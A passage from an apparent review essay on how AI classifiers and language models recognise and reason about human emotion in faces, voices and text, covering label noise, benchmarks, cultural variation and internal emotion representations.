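The same reasoning works for any set of categories. For an input x, the average loss is lowest when q(c) = p(label = c | x) for every category c. The best possible classifier therefore outputs the probability of each label given the face or voice, whatever the person felt. Adding more photographs labelled by similar annotators would bring the output closer to 0.80, not 0.40. Testing the classifier on more of these labels wouldn't expose the problem, because 80% of the new scowls would be labelled "angry", as predicted.

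Majority voting can widen the gap. If five people label each scowl and each has an independent 80% chance of choosing "angry", then "angry" will be the majority label for about 94% of scowls. If a developer trains a classifier on only the majority labels, its ideal output for "angry" when shown a scowl is about 0.94.

The ideal output matches the probability of the feeling only if p(label = c | x) equals p(feeling = c | x) for every input. Accurate self-reports would meet this condition. Annotators' labels can also meet it if, for each kind of face, annotators wrongly call as many people angry as they wrongly call calm. In the example, these errors don't cancel out. Of the 100 scowling people, 60 aren't angry, but annotators call 48 of them angry. The other 40 are angry, and annotators call only 8 of them calm.

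A classifier can still be useful when the two probabilities differ. If the faces that annotators call angry more often belong to people who are angry more often, the classifier can rank faces correctly, and a developer could correct its probabilities with a smaller set of self-reports. Someone who wants to know how a face will look to other people can use the 0.80 without correction.

Many current models are poor even at predicting what observers will say. Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Chehre*, asked 203 people to act out 40 emojis, transferred their movements to synthetic faces for privacy, and had about 30 people judge each of 2,111 videos. Given a short list of labels, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the one people rated highest for 43.5% of the videos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra did so for 42.7%. On the 300 videos that divided people most, a single set of ratings from Gemini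 came close to only about a quarter of the individual human responses. That share rose to 63% when the researchers ran Gemini 25 times and told it to answer as a different sort of person each time, such as someone friendly and submissive. Nobody had trained these models on the Chehre labels, so the result doesn't directly test the argument about training, but it shows that one answer from a model can be a poor guide to the range of things people see in a face.

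### Faces inside and outside the studio

Face classifiers do best on studio photographs, in which people hold a requested expression. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five widely used classifiers on pictures of children. All five were trained on AffectNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly of adults. Their accuracy on posed studio portraits ranged from 66% to 96%, with four of the five scoring at least 88%, but it was between 49% and 64% on CAFE, a more varied set of 1,192 photographs.

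Much of the drop may come from leaving the studio rather than from the children's faces, since the same classifiers scored 44% to 68% on AffectNet's own test photographs. The studio set was also small, at 80 pictures. The audit describes CAFE as naturalistic, but children posed for those photographs too, so we can't tell from the comparison how the classifiers handle felt emotion.

Videos of children reacting spontaneously come closer to that, and the classifiers did much worse on them. In one collection, always answering "happy" would have been right for 34% of the clips, and the five classifiers scored between 30% and 42%. The classifiers judged one frame at a time, and children move their mouths constantly as they talk, so a system that followed the movement might do better.

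The audit also found that all five classifiers shared a shortcut: they tended to label an open mouth as surprise, whatever the rest of the face was doing. Their accuracy on CAFE was 69% for closed-mouth faces and 46% for open-mouth ones, and 65% of their errors on open-mouth faces were "surprise". The more a child's jaw dropped, the more of the classifiers chose "surprise". They labelled 56% of the fearful faces "surprise" and 38% "fear".

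Hallmen and colleagues suggest that dropped jaws rarely appeared in the classifiers' training photographs without the label "surprise". If so, predicting surprise from a dropped jaw was a good way to reduce the loss on those photographs. This shortcut fails on children who open their mouths for other reasons.

The classifiers' internal activity contained more information about the difference between fear and surprise in these photographs than their answers reflected. The researchers kept the rest of each network unchanged and replaced its final step with a simple probe, trained on photographs of 108 of the CAFE children. On photographs of 46 other children, the probes were right 75% to 91% of the time, compared with 48% to 66% for the original classifiers. OpenFace 3.0, the worst of the originals, rose from 48% to 86%. So the original final steps, fitted to adult labels, didn't make good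 use of the information in the networks.

This is encouraging for developers, because labelled pictures of only 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the improvement. But the improvement was specific to the collection the pictures came from. When the researchers fitted the final step to three collections of children's faces and tested it on a fourth, the average gain was at most five percentage points, and two of the classifiers got worse. If the final step had learned what fear looks like in children generally, it should have done better on the fourth collection.

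### Why vision-language models miss rarer emotions

In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) on short videos. On a test with 11 equally common emotions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 39% of the videos, against 9% expected from guessing. A specialist video classifier trained on the same collection reached 44%, even though vision-language models have also learned about emotion from text.

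Gemini recognised common emotions much better than rare ones. Its F1 score was 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. The models often labelled disappointed people "sad" but almost never labelled sad people "disappointed". If the two expressions were simply hard to tell apart, we'd expect mistakes in both directions.

The training objective can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose 90 sad people and 10 disappointed people in the training data have the same downcast look. The ideal output for that look is 0.9 for sadness and 0.1 for disappointment, so a system that reports only its top answer will never report disappointment for it. If a developer balances the data so that half of these people are disappointed, the ideal output becomes 0.5 for each. The system will then report disappointment more often, though it hasn't learned anything new about faces.

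Agarwal and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they used the frequency of each emotion word in books as a stand-in. Gemini's F1 scores correlated at 0.79 with the frequency of the English words. This is weak evidence about the cause, because it covers only 11 emotions and the rarer ones may also be harder to see. The team also trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on about 1,500 videos with equal numbers of each emotion. This improved its recognition of the rarer emotions, which suggests it could pick up at least some of the relevant cues.

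The models also made little use of the order of events. A smile that fades and a smile that appears can contain the same frames in reverse, but they may mean very different things. Shuffling the frames lowered the F1 scores of two specialist video classifiers by about 15% on the 11-emotion test, but Gemini's score fell only from 0.38 to 0.36, and Qwen2.5-VL's barely changed. Some of the models improved modestly when given written descriptions of the movement between frames, with Qwen2.5-VL rising from 0.24 to 0.27, so the movement contained useful information that they had been missing.

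### How reading the answer changes the score

Some poor results come from how researchers prompt the model. EmoNet-Face-HQ is a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, and four psychology experts rated each one for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. The benchmark's paper concluded that vision-language models were on average no more reliable than guessing. But one of the prompts required every model to list exactly 25 emotions per face. A model that detected three would have to make up 22 more, and each of those would count against it.

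In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) rescored the benchmark's published results on the five emotions the experts agreed about most. They used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001, no better than chance, with the 25-emotion prompt. It scored 0.432 on the same portraits with a different prompt that did not make the same demand.

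The team then tested 11 open models. When the models wrote out their ratings, their average agreement with an individual expert was 0.425, below the 0.468 between two experts. The researchers next asked a separate question about each emotion, such as whether the face expressed elation, and recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes". Average agreement rose to 0.553, and every model scored above 0.468.

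A model's written answer can leave out information that its probabilities contain. Three of the four experts saw elation in one portrait, but a model called Gemma listed ten emotions for it without including elation. Gemma's probability of "yes" for elation was only about 1%, but that was higher than its probability for 84% of the portraits. The written list couldn't show this difference because each emotion was either on it or not. About half of the overall gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using probabilities.

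These results do not show that the models read faces better than psychologists. To turn probabilities into ratings, the researchers ranked the portraits and assigned ratings in the same proportions as the experts had. Without that step, the gain shrank from 0.128 to 0.021. Only one model beat a stricter standard, which was how well the average of three experts matched the fourth. On real photographs of posed expressions, the new method raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average but made two models worse. The portraits are also computer-generated, so the experts' ratings record perceived emotion rather than anything a person felt, and the training objective would reward matching those ratings.

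### Reading the transcript instead of the voice

The words in a voice recording often reveal the speaker's emotion, so a model can learn to predict the label from them more easily than from the sound. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) tested sound and words separately on MELD, a collection of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. A classifier that used only the sound reached an F1 score of 49.3%, weighted by how common each emotion was. One that used only an automatic transcript reached 51.5%. With human-made transcripts, the score was 60.9%.

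MELD's labels come from a majority vote of annotators, who presumably paid attention to the words as well. If a character says "I can't believe you did this" in an ambiguous tone, the annotators may choose "angry" largely because of the sentence. A classifier that does the same has learned the label correctly, so developers can't tell from a good score on such a dataset whether their system uses tone at all.

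*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark designed to separate the emotional cues in words from those in the voice. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions. In one, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones. In another, the words and tone match. A third uses sarcastic lines from television, in which the words and tone conflict, and the fourth uses wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. The researchers tested six models, one of which could take only text. For the conditions with words, they gave the models the transcript, the recording, or both.

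Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the transcripts of the neutral sentences. This sounds impressive, but the correct answer to every one of these questions was "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues calculated how well each model would do if it kept the same mix of answers but gave them at random:

expected accuracy = Σ p(c) q(c),

where p(c) is how often the model gives answer c and q(c) is how often c is correct. Here q is 1 for "neutral" and 0 for everything else, so the expected accuracy is simply the share of questions to which the model answers "neutral". For Gemini that was 96.6%, exactly its score. The result shows that it answered "neutral" almost every time, and nothing about whether it could recognise an emotion.

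When Gemini received only the recordings of those sentences, it scored 34.9%. That is low, but its mix of answers would have scored just 12.8% at random, so the tone was having some effect. The other conditions were less flattering:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro, recording only | Same answers at random | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 34.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
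| Matching words and tone | 37.6% | 16.9% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting words and tone | 36.9% | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| Laughs, sighs and similar sounds | 15.7% | 9.3% | 32.6% |

On the sarcastic lines, Gemini did slightly worse than a program that always gave the most common label. Gemini mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration", even when the correct answer was anger, disgust or sadness. Chen and colleagues think it could detect that the words and tone didn't match but couldn't tell which emotion the sarcasm expressed.

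Adding a transcript to the neutral sentences raised Gemini's score to 41.7% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, from 34.0% to 19.8%. The transcript added no information to the recording, so seeing the words in writing seems to have made Qwen more likely to answer "neutral".

The title's suggestion that audio language models "just transcribe" is therefore a little too strong, at least for Gemini. It may also be out of date for commercial voice models, because Google has released newer ones since Gemini 2.5 that could do considerably better. Chen and colleagues compared the models only with forms of guessing, so the results don't show how far the models fell short of people.

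### Where the tone gets lost

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguish three types of failure that can lead an audio language model to give a wrong answer about tone. Suppose someone says "You're leaving" with a rising pitch, as a question, and the model labels it a statement. In a perception failure, the part of the model that processes sound loses the rise in pitch. In an interpretation failure, the rise in pitch is preserved, but the model represents the sentence internally as a statement. In an underuse failure, the model represents it correctly as a question but still answers "statement".

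They looked for these failures in four open models, using recordings in which the same speakers said the same or nearly the same words in different tones. Some recordings contrasted questions with statements, and others contrasted emotions. They excluded one pairing of model and collection because the model had already trained on that collection, which left 11 pairings.

They first trained simple probes on the activity in each model's audio network to test whether it retained the tone. In three of the models, the probes could still recover the tone at the point where the audio network passes its output to the language model. The fourth, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, kept the difference between questions and statements but lost much of the information about emotion.

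Peng and Nuchged then examined how the language model interpreted the sound. A language model's last step converts its internal activity into probabilities for words. They applied this conversion at each earlier layer to see whether the activity already favoured "question" over "statement", or "angry" over the other emotions. In 8 of the 11 combinations, it favoured the correct answer fairly reliably at some late layer.

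Finally, they measured how much of this showed up in the models' answers. Each model answered from the transcript alone, from the recording, and from the transcript with a written note describing the tone. The share of the possible improvement that the recording provided is

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript).

If a model identifies 20% of the questions from the transcript, 35% from the recording and 70% with the note, its recovery is (35 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 30%. Three models recovered between 30% and 36% when telling questions from statements. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing. It answered "statement" to every recording, although a probe could separate the two perfectly using the model's internal activity. Recovery varied more for emotion. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92% on one collection of acted speech but 43% on another.

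Underuse was the main failure in 7 of the 11 combinations. Phi-4's two emotion results were perception failures, and another was partly an interpretation failure. In the remaining case, Audio Flamingo 3 did almost as well from the recording as with the note.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Peng and Nuchged also changed the internal activity to see whether the model's answers changed. They averaged a model's activity for angry clips, subtracted its average for neutral clips, and added the difference while the model processed other recordings. This steering made the answer "angry" more likely, and equivalent edits worked in all 18 cases they tried. In one case, the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni labelled "angry" rose from 37% to 100%. They also replaced the activity from one recording with the activity from another, such as a sad clip's with a happy clip's,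 and the answers again moved in the expected direction.

Steering the model strongly enough to identify every angry clip also made it label some neutral clips "angry". The steering biased the model towards one answer without making it better at telling the two tones apart. The edits also came late in the network, in one case at about the last layer. Activity there is close to the model's output, so a push towards "angry" might change the answer even if the model normally made little use of tone. Swapping activity between recordings is better evidence that the model uses tone, because that activity came from real speech and varied with the speaker's tone.

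The results suggest that these four models usually encode tone, but that it often affects their answers less than it could. The written note is a demanding standard because it gives the model the tone directly. But a lack of information can't easily explain why DeSTA failed to identify a single question, since its internal activity distinguished the questions perfectly.

### When a written claim contradicts the voice

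Models can also give too much weight to the text of a prompt. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, 2026) gave six audio language models recordings paired with written claims about the speaker. A happy recording might come with a claim that the speaker was angry and a warning that the description might not match the audio. Across tests of emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm, the models followed the false claim 78% of the time on average.

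This conflict differs from sarcasm because the claim is in the prompt rather than in the speaker's words. A person who reads that a speaker is angry may also start to hear anger in the voice. But most people would be more cautious after an explicit warning, and on the emotion items the six models followed the claim 69% to 99% of the time.

The team traced the mechanism in one model, Qwen2-Audio. They first trained a probe to identify the speaker's gender, which showed that information about the voice reached the language model but not that emotion survived equally well. Making the audio signal stronger didn't help. When the signal was five times its normal strength, the model still followed the claim and lost most of its ability to do the task.

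The researchers then tried to weaken the claim's influence by blocking the model's attention, the process by which it draws on earlier parts of its input. Blocking attention to the claim only at the moment of answering made no difference, because the model's representation of the question already contained the claim's content. When the model described the speaker freely, the researchers blocked attention to the claim in the middle layers for every word it generated. The share of descriptions that repeated the false emotion fell from 100% to 38%, and half of the descriptions now named the right one. The number of recordings was small, and other models may handle such claims differently.

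### When the speaker's own words conflict with the tone

*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 378 clips in which the words suggest one emotion and the voice another. A language model generated the situations and a speech generator produced the clips. Twelve people then rejected any clip in which the intended emotion wasn't clear from the voice. In one clip, someone angrily tells a companion "Well done" after the companion's recklessness has trapped them both. In another, a speaker says very calmly that the building is on fire.

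Systems that did well on ordinary acted speech did badly on the conflicting clips. A classifier built on the speech network HuBERT scored 80.1% on one acted collection but 32.9% on these clips. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 75.4% on another collection and 34.7% on the clips.

The conflict between words and tone may not explain the whole drop, because the new clips also use synthetic voices and most are in Chinese. The benchmark doesn't include the same voices speaking sentences that match their tone, which would have isolated the effect of the conflict. One classifier used features designed to capture the sound of speech more than its meaning, so the words should have misled it less than the others, but it still scored only 29.2%.

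Peng and colleagues also built a system in which one network supplies information about the sound and another about the meaning of the words. The system keeps the parts of each with the strongest signals, then learns how to combine them. The researchers trained it on ordinary collections with the usual cross-entropy loss, and it scored 59.4% on the conflicting clips. A developer can evidently reduce the dependence on words without changing the training objective. But the gain may come with lower accuracy on other speech. On a different collection of acted speech, which was new to the system and had no deliberate conflicts, it scored 51.1% while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.6%.

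### Whether people do the same

One reply is that people rely on words and context too. In a study by Le Mau and colleagues, people judging actors' faces relied more on the situation than on the face. A friend who hears "my dog died this morning" in a flat voice will rightly pay more attention to the words than to the tone. If words are usually the better evidence, a model that relies on them has learned something true about emotional speech.

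The reply works well against anyone who treats any use of the transcript as cheating, but less well where words are poor evidence. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people recognise sarcasm mainly from the voice. People rely on different cues in different situations, whereas several of these models kept following the text when it was neutral or when the researchers had warned them about it. DeSTA is an especially clear example because it called everything a statement, which a listener who could hear the difference between a question and a statement wouldn't do.

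Some of this behaviour, such as labelling every dropped jaw "surprise", seems fair to describe as mimicry, in the loose sense of reproducing patterns without tracking what they are about. But probes found distinctions in the face networks that the original classifiers' answers had missed, and the tone of a recording affected most of the audio models' answers to some extent. The evidence therefore doesn't support saying that the models learn only surface patterns.

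Better scores on these benchmarks would show that a model can detect an expression, which is only part of understanding an emotion. In the conflict tests built from speech, the correct answer always follows the tone or what it implies. A system that ignored the words and interpreted every tone correctly could therefore get a perfect score, and would still mistake a caller shivering from cold for a frightened one. Peng and colleagues wrote a situation for each of their clips, such as a soldier recording a last message to his parents before a suicide mission, but the models received only the audio. A harder test would play the same trembling "I love you" twice, describing the speaker first as the soldier and then as a man phoning home from a freezing platform, and check whether the model's answer changed.

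## How well language models reason about emotions

Tests that describe a person's circumstances in words can check whether a model can work out what that person feels from what has happened to them. For example, a written description can state that the person saying a trembling "I love you" is a soldier on a suicide mission, which a recording of those words would leave out.

### Standard tests of emotional intelligence

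In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. "Relief" scores one point because appraisal theory links relief to the end of something unpleasant. Any other answer scores zero, although a real person in his position might be overjoyed.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave this test and four others to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the earlier studies that had validated the tests.

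| What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| The mixture of emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| The most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| What they themselves would think in a stressful moment at work | 86% | 56% |
| What they themselves would do about a colleague's emotion | 75% | 45% |

The comparison between the last two rows is questionable. In one item, your boss complains that you neglected other work while finishing an important project. Someone who admits that they would think "my boss is always unfair" loses marks, even if they know that a calmer thought would help. A model has no workplace habits to report, so it presumably picks the answer that seems best.

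The human score of 56% on the fourth test is barely better than guessing. People choose two of four thoughts, two of which are helpful, and get half a point for each helpful one they choose, so someone choosing at random would average 50%.

The gap also depends on which people are tested. Most of the original samples were largely students. For a later part of the project, Schlegel and colleagues recruited 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62% on the original tests, two of which were shortened. But the models' 18-point lead on the first two tests is harder to dismiss, because those questions have the same meaning for a person and a model.

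ChatGPT-4 could also write such tests. The 467 adults found its versions about as hard as the originals on average, and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46). The quality was uneven, though, with people scoring 93% on its test of effective actions but only 47% on its test of mixed emotions. ChatGPT also wrote the answer key, so errors in the key may explain some of the low scores.

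Models have looked much weaker when tested on speech. *EmoS* (2026) tests the perception, understanding and management of emotion in speech. People scored 84.8%, while GPT-4o-Audio, now an old model, scored 54.1%. Guessing would give about 26%.

### Changing one cause at a time

A model might answer the Alfonso item correctly just because "relief" often appears near stories about bad bosses leaving. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues designed the questions in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) to make this kind of shortcut less useful.

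One test story is about Amy, who has applied to a state college and a private one. The story has eight versions, which vary which college she wants to attend, whether she believes she can influence the decision or thinks it is mostly random, and which college accepts her while the other rejects her. In half of them, the college that accepts her isn't the one she wants, so a model can't succeed by linking "accepted" with joy.

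A model might have to infer Amy's emotion from what she wanted and what happened, or what she wanted from her emotion and what happened. There were 1,280 questions in all, based on 20 background stories and including a second set that added a picture of the character's face. About 20 people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as correct.

On the college stories, individual people chose the majority's emotion 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 62% of the time. Guessing would score 25%. Claude was better than individual people at inferring whether characters thought they had control over the outcome (87% against 73%), but worse at inferring whether they felt safe (61% against 70%). These models are two years old, so current ones may well do better.

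A model that scores higher than people on this measure doesn't necessarily understand emotions better. A model that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%, while a thoughtful person with a defensible minority view would lose marks.

### How researchers decide which answer is right

Gandhi and colleagues originally used appraisal theory to assign each story an emotion. For example, a character should feel "resigned" if a bad outcome was expected and "devastated" if it was unexpected. In the stories about safety and expectation, these labels matched people's choices only 41% of the time, while people matched one another 69% of the time. If the researchers had kept these labels as the answer key, a model that reasoned like most people would have failed a large part of the test.

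*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) used an answer key based on theory and found that models scored about 35 to 40% above chance. It is hard to know how many of the remaining errors came from the models and how many from the theory. The models relied mainly on the outcome and whether it was fair, and made little use of who was responsible. That weakness is probably real, because newer models also struggle to judge who was responsible when the answer key comes from the people who had the experience.

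Answer keys set by majority vote can mark reasonable answers wrong when people disagree. In *PerSo* (2026), which tests models on real-world persuasion, models scored from 20.5% to 59% on identifying emotions, while most scored between 60% and 80.5% on identifying intentions. Human annotators also agreed least about emotions, so some of the models' "errors" may be readings that a reasonable person would share.

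EQ-Bench 3 instead ranks models by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 compare their replies in difficult role-plays. This allows for more than one good reply, but the ranking reflects an older language model's judgments of emotional intelligence.

### Familiar questions

The full item lists for three of Schlegel and colleagues' five tests are publicly available online, so the models' training data may include them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) shows that this is a realistic worry. Given an item from a short personality questionnaire, GPT-4o could identify both the questionnaire and the trait the item measured, extraversion.

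Researchers can estimate how much familiarity with test questions helps a model by rewording them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found that accuracy fell by 7 points on average and by about 20 points in law and ethics. If accuracy on emotion tests fell similarly, Schlegel and colleagues' models would score 74% after a 7-point drop, still well ahead of people, and 61% after a 20-point drop, about level with the adults in the later sample.

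The better evidence against memorisation comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who generated new questions for their experiment. Models still did about as well as individual people on many of them. However, the plots can still be familiar, since many people have written about experiences such as being rejected by a college.

### Unfamiliar cultures

Schlegel and colleagues' tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and an answer that is right there may be wrong elsewhere. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning to many people in East Asia but may look festive to others. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on scenes like this in seven languages. For each scene, at least five native speakers chose from 14 emotions, and the majority answer counted as correct.

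Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on the written scenes, at 47%. It scored 58% in English and 36% in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English but only 30% in Japanese.

These scores are a poor guide to everyday cases because Dai and colleagues kept only scenes for which language models had predicted different emotions in different languages. A single native speaker would also sometimes disagree with the majority. But neither point easily explains why English speakers' reactions were so much easier to predict than Japanese speakers'.

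Prompting a model in the local language doesn't always improve its answers. On the Japanese scenes with pictures, the model Gemma 3 scored 30% with instructions in Japanese and 44% with instructions in English. *CULEMO* (2025), which covers six languages including Amharic and Hindi, similarly found that an English prompt naming the country often worked better than a prompt in the local language. Models may have learned more about other cultures' emotions than their answers to prompts in those cultures' languages show.

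### One person's feelings and the typical reaction

When a test's answer key is set by majority vote, a model can score well by predicting how people usually react. To find out whether models can infer what a particular person felt, researchers need to ask that person.

For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 true stories from people who also reported what they had felt and how they had seen the situation. For 500 of the stories, five strangers each read the story and guessed at both. The researchers scored the guesses of the strangers and of six language models against the storytellers' own reports.

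The researchers also tested whether the models responded to a person's reasons. Suppose someone who has lost her job blames herself, while a stranger who reads her story blames the employer. The researchers gave a model the story with her explanation, then with the stranger's, and checked whether the model's ratings changed in the same direction as the difference between the two people's ratings. The table shows F1 scores averaged story by story and how strongly each model's ratings of the situation responded to the new explanation.

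| | Negative emotions | Positive emotions | Response to changed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.56 | 0.62 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.49 | moderate to strong |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | moderate to strong |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.62 | 0.51 | moderate to strong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.45 | weaker |
| PsyLLM | 0.59 | 0.44 | weaker |
| EmoLLaMA | 0.53 | 0.22 | almost none |

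Most of the models identified negative emotions better than strangers did. They were worse at identifying positive ones, often missing hope and gratitude, though Claude did slightly better than the strangers when the researchers pooled the labels from all the stories.

Llama's results show how relying on such scores can mislead. It identified negative emotions better than the strangers did, but its ratings varied less with the reasons behind those emotions than those of the three models above it. It could have identified the emotions by learning which ones usually go with losing a job, without using much information about how this person saw the loss.

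Reasoning could also make the models less accurate. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 explain how the storyteller saw the situation and then use that explanation to identify emotions, the model's F1 score for negative emotions fell by 0.10. The models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with the majority by about 7 points. The results may differ because reasoning pulls a model towards the typical reaction, which helps when the answer key is a majority vote but can hurt when it is one person's report.

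Conversations seem even harder. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 people hold 200 conversations with language models and label changes in their own mood as they went. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict the labels. Ten had F1 scores between 0.13 and 0.14. With partial credit for similar emotions, the best score was 0.28.

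The task is difficult partly because participants chose when to add a label and picked from 20 words in a standard mood questionnaire. A model could recognise that someone was tense but be marked wrong for predicting "nervous" when the person had chosen "jittery", or for predicting a label where the person hadn't added one.

With partial credit, the models averaged 0.31 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one. All 11 models showed this gap, but the groups had only six and five people, so a few unusual participants could account for much of it. The questionnaire's words may also describe some people's moods poorly. Giving the models a participant's psychological profile and starting mood didn't improve most models' overall scores.

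Recognising a person's mood and knowing what they would like to hear were also fairly separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at predicting emotions when scoring allowed partial credit, while Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant would prefer. Opus was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people who did the same task on seven of the conversations scored between 50% and 72%.

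### Whether emotion-specific training helps

*The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* distinguishes between emotional competence that developers deliberately train into an AI system and competence that emerges from general training. If emotion labels add understanding, models trained on them should do better than similar models that weren't.

Language models trained on emotion-labelled data get better at predicting labels of the same kind. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) trained the small model Mistral 7B to rate the intensity of emotions in text, and it then beat every general model tested without such training, including GPT-4. Because Mistral was trained on this task, the result doesn't show that it could explain why anyone was afraid.

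General ability seems to matter more than training on emotion data in tests of emotional reasoning. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) trained small models on artificial examples of emotional reasoning. Mistral's score for understanding complex emotions rose from 0.14 to 0.22, but remained below the scores of the strongest models without the extra training. *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small specialist emotion models mostly did much worse than general language models, but combining the two worked better than using the general models alone.

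The two specialists in Sun and colleagues' study also did worse than the general models at naming emotions. PsyLLM, trained on artificial counselling conversations, was the best of the six at rating how storytellers saw their situations, but this didn't help it identify their emotions. EmoLLaMA, trained on emotion-analysis data, gave the explanations that overlapped most with the storytellers' own wording, but its ratings barely changed when the reasons did. That looks a lot like mimicry, but we can't attribute it to the emotion training, because EmoLLaMA is built on Llama 2, a much older model than the general ones in the comparison.

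A fairer comparison is between a model and a trained copy of it. *EmoLLM* (2026) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, training the copy to reason about how people appraise their situations. The copy scored better on measures of emotional intelligence across four datasets. Its factual accuracy also rose by 14 to 33 points, so it may have learned to handle these tasks better in general. The training also taught a way of reasoning, which gives a model much more information than a bare label such as "fear".

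Observers' labels are also a limited guide to what speakers say they feel. El-Tawil and colleagues trained speech and text models on observers' ratings and found that the models predicted those ratings better than the speakers' own. The models largely failed to predict how calm or excited speakers felt. They were better at predicting how pleasant speakers' feelings were when the content mattered to the speakers personally.

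There is good evidence that emotion labels teach models to predict labels, and some evidence that worked examples of emotional reasoning improve small models. To test whether labels alone add understanding, researchers could train one copy of a strong model on labels and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare how well the copies respond when a person's reasons change.

### Two ways to interpret success

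Gandhi and colleagues conclude that language models seem to have acquired "a conceptual understanding" of emotions. Their best evidence is that models can infer a character's feelings from her wishes, and her wishes from her feelings, across versions of a story that differ in a single fact. A functionalist could say that understanding disappointment mostly consists of grasping these connections.

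A sceptic can reply that people write constantly about why they feel as they do, in novels, advice columns and complaints about college admissions, so a model could learn what people usually say about someone in Amy's position. It should then do well when the answer key is a majority vote, and less well with unfamiliar cultures or individuals. It might also be poor at predicting when people will disagree. Sun and colleagues tested this last point on four of their models, and found them close to random at identifying which aspects of a situation people would see differently.

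But knowing what people usually feel is part of understanding emotions, and the bereavement counsellor relies on it too. Strangers also did poorly at identifying what Sun and colleagues' storytellers had felt, and nobody concludes from this that the strangers lack emotional understanding. Personality profiles helped the models little, but a profile is weak evidence of how someone felt on a particular occasion.

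The stronger models in Sun and colleagues' study also tended to adjust their ratings when a person's reasons changed. A model that had learned only the usual reaction to a situation wouldn't do this, so the result is evidence against the simplest sceptical view.

The sceptic could answer that the model's training text also includes what people say when they have unusual reasons. If the model has learned what people say about enough combinations of circumstances, its answers may match those of someone who understands, and researchers can't tell the two apart with a written test alone.

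## What language models represent internally about emotions

A model's internal activity can provide evidence that written tests can't. If a model has a concept of fear, the same internal pattern should appear in response to descriptions of frightening situations that share few words, and changing the pattern should change what the model does. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published the most extensive search for such patterns so far, which examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

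### How to find an emotion concept in a model

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions in these numbers associated with particular emotions.

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student losing a scholarship or a neighbour wanting to put up a fence. Each story had to follow a character who felt the emotion, without using the word or any direct synonym. This gave 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion.

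The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging over the 1,200 stories gave one list of numbers per emotion. From this they subtracted the average for all the emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. They also recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main ways in which it varied, and removed those from each list too. In symbols,

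v = m(e) − m, and then v′ = v − Σ (v · p) p,

where m(e) is the average activity for emotion e, m is the average for all 171 emotions, and the sum runs over the main directions p in which the neutral dialogues varied.

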